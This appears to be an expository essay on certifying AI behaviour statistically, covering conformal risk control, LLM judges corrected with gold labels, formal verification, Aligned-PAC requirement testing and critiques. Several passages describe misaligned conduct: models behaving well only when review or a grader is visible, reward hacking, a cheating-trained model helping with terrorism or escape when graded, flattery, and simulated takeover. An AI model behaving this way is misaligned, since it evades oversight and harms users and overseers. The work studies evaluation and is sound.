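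Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the assumption that the loss never rises with λ, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α is. The clinic could easily break this assumption by measuring the share of the model's answers that are unsound, because a stricter threshold may remove proportionally more sound answers than unsound ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee's underlying requirement is stability, meaning that one additional example barely changes the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) limits the excess over α to the order of sqrt(ln m / n) when there are m possible settings.

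*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) extends the method from predictions to policies. It uses data from a safe policy to set a parameter that controls the new policy's distribution of actions (for a language model, its answers). The expected loss may not fall steadily with this parameter either, so the extension needs its own proof.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few gold labels

The clinic may have 100,000 answers and only enough physicians to read 1,000 of them. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. An automatic judge marks every answer, physicians mark a random subset, and the subset shows how far off the judge is:

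corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (gold mark − judge's mark) on the subset

The expected value of this estimate is the true gold rate, however bad the judge is. With N answers marked by the judge and n by physicians, its standard error is

sqrt( Var(judge's mark) / N + Var(gold mark − judge's mark) / n )

Suppose the judge flags 2.0% of the 100,000 answers as unsound. Among the 1,000 answers that physicians also read, the judge missed 19 unsound answers and wrongly flagged 4 sound ones. The gold rate in that sample therefore exceeds the judge's rate by 1.5 percentage points, and the differences between the two marks have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Adding the 1.5 points to the judge's 2.0% gives a corrected rate of 3.5%. The standard error is sqrt(0.0196/100,000 + 0.0225/1,000), or 0.0048, so the 95% confidence interval is 3.5% plus or minus about 0.9 points.

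Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the physicians' 1,000 marks. If the judge marked a million answers instead of 100,000, the interval would hardly change. The physicians' marks alone would give an estimate of about 3.5%, plus or minus 1.1 points. Using the judge therefore narrows the interval about as much as adding 500 physicians' marks would.

The 0.9-point margin also depends on a normal approximation, and the correction is based on only 23 disagreements. Hoeffding's inequality requires no approximation, but because the difference between two marks can range from −1 to 1, it would give a one-sided margin of at least 7.7 points. The corrected rate is a good estimate, but a clinic that needs a strict guarantee must use a sharper inequality or more labels.

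The correction applies to one judge and one model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring a single one, because a judge's error rates may differ between those models. Small changes to the judge can also affect its verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge became more lenient when most of the examples in its prompt were acceptances, but not correspondingly stricter when most were rejections.

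Better judges reduce these problems but don't remove them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark that asks which of two answers is better. The more accurate judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but one of the stronger ones, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. Majority votes helped little because the errors were not independent. With a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

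### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate the most that a judge can contribute. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the gold marks. They prove that no unbiased method can make n gold labels worth more than

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, even with unlimited marks from the judge. The theorem covers pass-or-fail marks and randomly chosen gold labels. In the clinic's example ρ² is about 0.35, so 1,000 gold labels can be worth at most about 1,550.

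Their main result concerns judges that are no more accurate than the model they judge. If the judge agrees with the gold marks at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives acceptable answers, then ρ² is at most one half. Using the judge therefore helps at most as much as doubling the number of gold labels.

To see how the limit arises, suppose a model fails on 1% of questions. The judge catches every failure but also flags an equal number of good answers, so it is also wrong on 1% of questions. Half of its flags are false alarms, but we need gold labels to find that out. Here ρ² is 0.495, so 1,000 gold labels combined with the judge are about as informative as 1,980 gold labels alone. This is close to the best case for that error rate, because a judge that missed some failures would help less.

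High agreement with the gold marks doesn't by itself make a judge useful. A judge that approved every answer of this model would agree with them 99% of the time without giving any information about which answers are wrong.

Without correction, a weaker judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the clinic uses its answers as the key. Both models get those 80 right. Model A also gets 10 of the other 20 right, and model B gets 15. On those 20 questions, the key counts right answers as errors and wrong answers as correct. Model A therefore scores 90 and model B scores 85, although B has 95 correct answers and A has 90.

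Dorner and colleagues measured the possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With pass-or-fail marks, the savings factor stayed below two except when the strongest models judged the much weaker LLaMA2-7B, and on MMLU it was often far below. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings a little. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends only on how a judge's accuracy compares with that of the model it judges.

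Judges can save more gold labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there are enough data to train a specialized evaluator. An established model can also be a good judge of a smaller, cheaper one. But evaluating a new model that may be better than every available judge takes the same order of magnitude of gold labels as it would without a judge. The same limits apply when crowdworkers replace experts.

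### Gold labels are measurements too

All of these corrections treat the gold label as the truth, but even careful annotators can disagree about the right label. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, the study of prompts and leniency, the human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed with them at only 0.17 to 0.36, so the human labels were clearly the better measurement, though still an imperfect one.

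Gold labels sometimes come from a model instead of people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that human experts scored 15 of the 54 items in its code-quality test, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model.

Suppose the clinic's physicians overlook a quarter of unsound answers and never flag sound ones. A gold rate of 3.5% then means about 4.7% of answers are unsound, which is outside the interval of 3.5% ± 0.9 points. More marks from equally careful physicians would narrow the interval around 3.5%. To detect the error, the clinic needs a different kind of evidence, such as a panel that checks answers against patients' records. The specification gap is now the difference between the physicians' verdict and actual soundness. It is probably much smaller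 than the grader's gap, but the theorem still does not bound it.

### Proofs against a written specification

Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof that a system meets a mathematical specification for every permitted input. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending this approach to advanced AI. Their proposal combines a model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a method for proving that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. They want developers to have to demonstrate that their systems are safe above certain levels of risk or capability, as operators of critical infrastructure already do.

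A proof has advantages over a sample because it covers rare inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker, and it stays valid when the distribution of inputs changes. If the specification is the measured loss, the empirical risk and the sampling gap are zero, so the violation rate of the target property equals the specification gap.

A specification for the program that sorts names by the numerical codes of their characters might require only that no name have a lower code than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement, so a better specification also requires the output to contain exactly the same names as the input. Someone could then prove that the sorting program meets this specification for every possible list, and it would still put "Émile" after "Zoe". The proof would establish how the program orders names with accents, which the unit tests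 didn't cover, but not whether readers want that order.

Critics of the programme doubt that anyone can write an adequate specification or world model for systems that deal with people. A proof that a dosing program never exceeds the safe maximum for a patient's weight assumes that the recorded weight is right. If a nurse enters pounds where the program expects kilograms, the proof is still valid, but the dose is more than twice what it should be. To prove that the program does not harm the patient, the model would also have to describe the patient's body and behaviour. The objection is weaker for narrow systems with well-understood surroundings, such as a controller that must keep a pump's pressure within limits.

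In 2024 ARIA, a British government research agency, began funding tools for this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. Better tools can make proofs easier to produce and world models more detailed. They can also help people examine a specification, for example by generating cases it permits so that people can judge whether they are acceptable. People still have to make that judgement, so a specification, like a gold label, is a measurement of what they want.

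### Consequences and reasons

Physicians can judge from the text of an answer whether it states the right dose or omits a known side effect. The main obstacles to measuring such properties are cost and human error, and the methods above deal well with cost.

Other properties depend on what happens later. An answer may look sound but lead some patients to stop taking their medicine and be hospitalized three months later. The clinic can make hospital admission the loss and follow a random sample of patients, much as the diabetes simulation used blood sugar as its measure. It would then have a valid bound on admissions, but only after three months, and only for the model it used at the time. To learn how many admissions the advice caused, it would also need a comparison group that received different advice. If the possible harm is irreversible or affects many people at once, waiting for the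 outcome defeats the purpose of a certificate. A single event that affects everyone also violates the assumption that the examples are independent.

Properties that depend on a system's reasons are even harder to certify. Suppose one model gives careful advice to everyone, while another does so only when it detects signs that physicians will review the answer. If every question in the sample carries those signs, both models can produce the same answers. As in the argument of the two worlds, no number of gold labels on such questions would then distinguish them. The clinic could remove the signs from some questions and compare the answers, provided it knows which signs the model responds to. Honesty raises the same difficulty, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and physicians who read the statement can judge only whether it is true. Certifying honesty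 would require measuring what the model believes, for example from its internal computations, and showing that this measurement is accurate.

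## Testing generalization across many requirements

A held-out test covers only the requirements that someone thought to test. The clinic could certify that its model rarely states a wrong dose, and the model could still give careless advice to pregnant patients. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose treating requirements the way learning theory treats examples. The developer trains a model on some requirements and tests it on others from the same source to estimate how it would do on untested requirements.

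They present this as an approach to the alignment problem, which they define as the gap between the objective designers care about and the one used for learning. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, generalizes probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs to get close to the lowest possible loss with high probability.

### Requirements as samples

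A requirement, which the paper calls a proxy, consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution D of examples and a limit τ. A model meets the requirement if its expected loss on examples from D is at most τ. For example, the clinic might require that at most 5% of answers to questions about children's doses be unsound, and that at most 1% of answers to complaints be rude.

The definition includes the distribution because success on one kind of example may not carry over to another. A cow detector trained and tested on photographs of grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand.

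Requirements in turn come from a distribution T, and the aim is a model h with a low probability of violating a fresh one:

P_{(ℓ, D, τ) ~ T}( E_{x ~ D}[ ℓ(h, x) ] > τ )

Chamon and Ribeiro's constrained learning uses a fixed list of requirements of the same form. An Aligned-PAC learner instead sees n requirements drawn from T. It may draw m examples in total from their distributions, choosing as it goes which requirement to sample next. The theory therefore has to give both the number of requirements and the number of examples a learner needs.

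Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the example of a neural network that drives a car to explain why separate limits are needed. The designers want safe and comfortable driving, which they can't write as a formula, so they train the network to predict what human drivers do. Humans often roll through stop signs, so even perfect imitation would break the law. Averaging the loss can also hide dangerous errors. On a wide road, a human may drive slightly to the left or slightly to the right, and the network's log loss rises slightly if its probabilities for these paths don't match how often humans take them. A network that gives equal probability to hitting an obstacle and going around it is dangerous, but obstacles are so rare that this error barely changes the average loss.

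Suppose obstacles appear in one of every 10,000 driving situations. In those situations, network A gives the human's evasive manoeuvre a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats, and network B gives it 99%, for a loss of 0.01 nats. Averaged over all situations, this difference is only 0.00007 nats. If A's loss is 0.001 nats lower than B's on ordinary roads, A has the lower average loss, and designers who choose by that average will pick A even though it drives into half of the obstacles.

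A separate loss for obstacles doesn't help if the designers then average it with the other losses. Suppose the limits are 0.10 for imitation loss on ordinary roads and 0.01 for the collision rate. Network C has an imitation loss of 0.02 and a collision rate of 0.05, while network D has 0.09 and 0.005. C has the lower average, 0.035 compared with 0.0475, but only D meets both limits. Reducing imitation loss below 0.10 doesn't improve the Aligned-PAC objective, so C's low imitation loss can't offset its collision rate.

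The obstacle requirement also has its own examples, so it no longer matters how rare obstacles are on real roads. Designers must instead decide how much probability the requirement gets within T. If it is one of 1,000 equally likely requirements, a network that fails it and meets all the others has a violation probability of only 0.1%. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that these probabilities determine the relative importance of the requirements.

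### The gap between training and unseen requirements

A model may do better on the requirements it was trained on than on new ones. To measure the difference, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the squared violation, which is zero for a requirement that the model meets and otherwise the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds the limit. Let r_t(h) be the expected loss on requirement t and τ_t its limit, both between 0 and 1. The average squared violation is

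R(h; T) = E_{t ~ T}[ max(0, r_t(h) − τ_t)² ]

and the mis-alignment gap is

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_train)

where T_train gives each training requirement the same probability.

This gap is a sampling gap, with requirements in place of examples. Despite its name, it does not measure how far T is from what the designers want. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements, because a model that violates every requirement equally badly has a gap of zero.

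The simplest way to estimate the gap for a finished model is equal allocation. The developer draws N fresh requirements from T and N from the training list, and tests the model on k fresh examples for each. The estimated gap is the difference between the two average squared violations. It is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

both rounded up. For ε = δ = 0.05, this takes 14,023 fresh requirements and 560,920 examples. Even then the estimate is coarse, since an average squared violation of 0.05 could mean that the model exceeds every limit by 0.22.

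Each requirement needs more than one example because squaring biases the estimate. Suppose a model fails exactly half the examples of a requirement whose limit is one half, so the true violation is zero. With one example, the measured loss is 0 or 1, so the squared violation is 0 or 1/4 and averages 1/8 over many such requirements. With k examples, it averages 1/(8k). Drawing more requirements does not reduce this error, so k must grow as ε shrinks, and the total number of examples grows as 1/ε³.

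A multilevel estimator reduces the bias with fewer examples when ε is very small. It starts with a rough estimate from many requirements with one example each, then adds corrections. For each correction, it draws a requirement with 2, 4, 8 or more examples, calculates the squared violation from all of them, and subtracts the average of the squared violations from each half. In the case above, the rough estimate is 1/8 and the corrections average −1/16, −1/32 and so on, so the total approaches zero. The errors of the two halves largely cancel, so corrections based on many examples vary little and the estimator needs only a few such corrections. The developer repeats the procedure and takes the median, and the total number of examples grows only as 1/ε².

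With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05, however, the multilevel estimator uses fewer examples than equal allocation only when ε is below about 0.0015. At ε = 0.05, it would use 16.9 million examples, while equal allocation would use 560,920. It also uses about 300 times as many fresh requirements as equal allocation at every ε. A more careful analysis would probably lower these counts, but equal allocation is the better choice for a developer who has to write requirements by hand.

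Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove that, for any estimator, the number of examples and the number of requirements must each grow at least as fast as 1/ε². For requirements, this holds even if the estimator is given the model's exact loss on each one. If a model fails some requirements completely and meets the rest perfectly, finding the share it fails is like estimating the bias of a coin. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but differ in size. At ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is 10 fresh requirements, while equal allocation uses 21,911.

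### A certificate from 120 requirements

A developer who only wants to know whether serious violations are rare needs far less data. The clinic fixes its model, draws n requirements from T and k examples for each, and accepts the model only if its measured loss is within the limit on every requirement. Let γ be the excess over a limit that the clinic is willing to overlook, and let ε be the share of requirements that the model may violate by more than γ. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua set

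k = ln 2 / (2γ²) and n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

again rounded up. For ε = δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the clinic needs 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in all.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a requirement that the model violates by more than 0.1 passes with probability at most exp(−2 · 35 · 0.1²), or about 0.497, so the test detects such a violation with probability at least 0.503. If the model violates more than 5% of requirements by this much, each randomly drawn requirement fails its test with probability at least 0.05 · 0.503, or about 0.0252. The probability that all 120 requirements pass is then at most (1 − 0.0252)¹²⁰, or about 0.047.

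The clinic can test fewer requirements if it uses more examples for each. With 115 examples each, 67 requirements are enough. It would need at least 59 even if it knew every loss exactly, because a model that violates 5% of requirements would pass all of 58 randomly drawn requirements more than 5% of the time.

A model that violates more than 5% of the requirements in T by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing. As with the Seldonian test, this does not mean that a model that passed has a 95% chance of being acceptable.

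The certificate allows serious failures. If a requirement limits collisions to 1%, a network with a collision rate of 11% is still within the tolerance of γ = 0.1. Lowering γ to 0.01 fixes this, but requires 3,466 examples for each requirement, or 415,920 in all. The network may also violate the remaining 5% of requirements by any amount, and these could include the most important ones.

The test also rejects many good models. Suppose every requirement limits failures to 5%. With 35 examples, a model passes a requirement only if it fails at most one of them. A model that fails 2% of examples would pass a given requirement 85% of the time, but it would pass all 120 only about twice in a billion attempts. To have a better than even chance of passing them all, it would need a failure rate of about 0.3%. The theorem doesn't guarantee that good models will pass, and a clinic that wants to accept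 the 2% model would need more examples. With 500 for each requirement, or 60,000 in all, that model would pass all 120 more than 99% of the time.

The guarantee requires independent draws from T. If the clinic's staff wrote 12 requirements and made ten variations of each, the 120 tests might reveal little more than 12 would. Each new version of a rejected model must be tested on fresh requirements and given its own share of δ, as with repeated Seldonian tests.

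### Training on many limits at once

Gradient descent can't directly minimize the share of violated requirements, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves that share unchanged. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose proxy-boosting, which trains on an ordinary weighted average of the losses and changes the weights between rounds:

1. Train a model to minimize the weighted average, starting with equal weights.
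2. Measure the model's loss on fresh examples from every training requirement.
3. Multiply each requirement's weight by exp(η · (measured loss − limit)), where η is a small positive number, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. After B rounds, return an ensemble that picks one of the B models at random each time someone uses it.

If the models keep violating a requirement, its weight grows until the requirement dominates the average. Training can then hardly lower the average without meeting that requirement.

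The theorem makes two strong assumptions. One is that a single model in the class meets every requirement with a slack of at least γ. The other concerns the training step, which the paper calls an oracle. For any weights that come up, the oracle must return a model whose weighted expected loss is within some ξ < γ of the lowest possible. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that this is not a claim that gradient descent always finds the best model. If both assumptions hold, write ρ = γ − ξ and let n be the number of training requirements. With η = ρ/2 and one fresh example per requirement in each round,

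B ≥ 32 ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

rounds are enough for the ensemble to meet every training requirement with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 100 requirements, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the formula requires 24,355 rounds, each of which trains a model. Strict safety limits require many more. Because a loss can't be negative, a collision limit of 1% leaves a slack of at most 0.01, which raises the number to at least 2.4 million. A requirement that permits no failures leaves no slack, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A round could be a short fine-tuning run. Fewer rounds may also be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that they are.

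The guarantee also applies to the average over the ensemble. If nine networks never collide and a tenth collides in 10% of obstacle situations, the average collision rate is 1%. The ensemble meets the limit, but a passenger may get the tenth network.

The guarantee is limited to the training requirements because the proof controls the measurement error for each of them and never refers to the rest of T. An ensemble could meet all 100 and fail most others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a learner needs in general, but the description-length argument gives an answer in a simple case. If a model described in C bits truly meets all n training requirements, then with probability at least 1 − δ it violates at most a share

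(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

of the requirements in T. For a 1,000-bit model and a share of 5%, n has to be about 13,900. The held-out certificate needs only 120 requirements, whatever the size of the model, although it overlooks violations of up to 0.1.

### Testing the training process

In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Adam Kalai proposes sampling whole environments instead. Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI and co-authored both hallucination theorems, wants to evaluate the code that trains and aligns a model rather than the finished model.

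Each environment is a simulated world with its own synthetic training data and simulated inhabitants. The training code runs from scratch in this world and produces a model. The simulation then continues with that model in use, and a program checks whether the result counts as a failure. Failure could mean unfairness, an AI takeover, or someone using the AI to kill everyone. Developers could therefore observe long-term and irreversible consequences, which they can't safely wait for in reality.

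Code that passes in every sampled environment probably fails in few others from the same distribution. Code that fails in 5% of environments has less than a 5% chance of passing in every one of 59 independently sampled environments. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, developers would need 2,995 environments and would have to train a model from scratch in each. Kalai acknowledges that the proposal is expensive and needs to be made more efficient.

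Aligned-PAC validation fixes one model and varies the requirements, so its certificate applies to the model that the developer will deploy. Kalai instead varies the world, and each world produces a different model, so his guarantee would apply to a model that the developer has yet to train in the real world. It would hold only if the real world could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. He concedes that this is a problem and that the simulators may be too strict or too simple. But he argues that a broad range of simulations is safer than a single detailed one, because developers learn nothing reliable from the single one if it is wrong, while many different ones may expose a flaw. This is a good reason to vary the environments, but it doesn't help with a flaw that none of them can trigger.

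### Whether alignment is a generalization problem

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that held-out requirements protect against flaws in the training objective. If a coding model has only learned to exploit gaps in its training tests, it should fail requirements that test for other things. Success on unseen requirements is evidence that the model has learned something the requirements have in common.

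*Broadening the training set for alignment* also presents generalization as one way to view the problem. It suggests training models on more types of decisions in more contexts, including decisions about whether to evade human control, because broader training usually improves generalization in neural networks. It warns that this could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

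Critics reply that designers misjudge aligned behaviour even on familiar inputs. Training environments contain wrong labels, bugs and openings for unexpected strategies, so the behaviour that scores best is often not what the designers intended. An aligned model would sometimes tell raters things they don't want to hear and lose points for it. On this view, training selects the wrong behaviour from the start, and a model that generalizes well will carry the error to new requirements.

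Suppose the clinic's raters mark down any answer that might upset a patient. On a typical requirement with a limit of 5%, a frank model fails 8% of examples and a soothing one fails 0.2%. The soothing model would probably pass the test of 120 requirements, and the frank one would almost certainly fail.

Critics also argue that models tend to correct their mistakes about facts but not their mistakes in values. If a model has learned a wrong dose, the pharmacy's software may reject its prescription, and the model then has a reason to find the mistake, whatever its goal. If it has learned to flatter patients, the flattery causes no such failure, so the model has no reason to change unless it already aims to behave as its designers intended.

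A defender of held-out requirements can reply that an error must affect most requirements to escape detection. The clinic could base some requirements on raters' marks, others on physicians' audits, and others on hospital records. If the soothing model's answers led patients to delay treatment, the model would meet the requirements based on raters' marks but fail those based on hospital records. A single training objective doesn't provide this check. The reply holds only if the sources contain different errors, and the test can't show whether they do. If they all share an error, the clinic is in the same position as the company that could not tell its two worlds apart.

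Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not dispute this. They write that "All of our guarantees are relative to the chosen proxy distribution", and leave open how to choose requirements that represent what people want. They suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones by examining where candidate models fail. But the agent could have the same blind spots as the model under test, and adapting its requirements to that model would break the assumption that T is fixed. The two sides therefore disagree less about the theorems than about how many mistakes the requirements would share in practice, which nobody has measured.

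Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *You Are What You Eat*, which is that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs. The paper concludes that standard tests can't assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. Most current alignment methods shape the training data, which determines the network's internal structure only indirectly.

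They also describe how learning might favour an unintended solution even when the training objective is right. In singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models such as neural networks, each solution has a loss ℓ and a complexity λ. After n examples, Bayesian inference favours an unintended solution u over the intended solution v by log-odds of approximately

n · (ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) · ln n

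Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.001 nats per example lower than the unintended one, but its complexity is higher by 100. Bayesian inference then favors the unintended solution until the number of training examples, n, reaches about 1.4 million. The formula is an approximation for large n, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training does not necessarily find the solutions that Bayesian inference favors.

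This objection does not affect the certificate for 120 requirements, because its proof does not depend on how the model computes its answers. The unintended solution in the example also has a higher loss, and a requirement focused on the situations where it fails could expose it, just as the obstacle requirement exposes a dangerous driver. But no test drawn from T can expose a model that misbehaves only in situations that T leaves out, such as when its input gives no sign that physicians will review its answers.

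*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an experiment that Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported in August 2026. They deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the regular version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but it did such things when the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Testing the model against a set of requirements about terrorism and escape would not have revealed this if none of them mentioned grading.

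In a 2025 experiment that the essay also describes, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. For example, it suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines. Developers evidently can't assume they know how far a trait will spread. This is a reason to test many kinds of requirements, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recommend, and also to test each one under different circumstances, such as whether the model can see a grader.

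T can't include situations in which nobody can evaluate a loss. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 post that evhub adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes inner alignment as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in situations they can't check. evhub considered the models of the time pretty well aligned, and thought people could still understand their behaviour by reviewing it directly. If later models act in ways that no one can review, held-out requirements will cover only the behaviour that people can still judge. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a mathematical science of how data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. They consider the objection that this may be intractable, and reply that being difficult doesn't make the work unnecessary.
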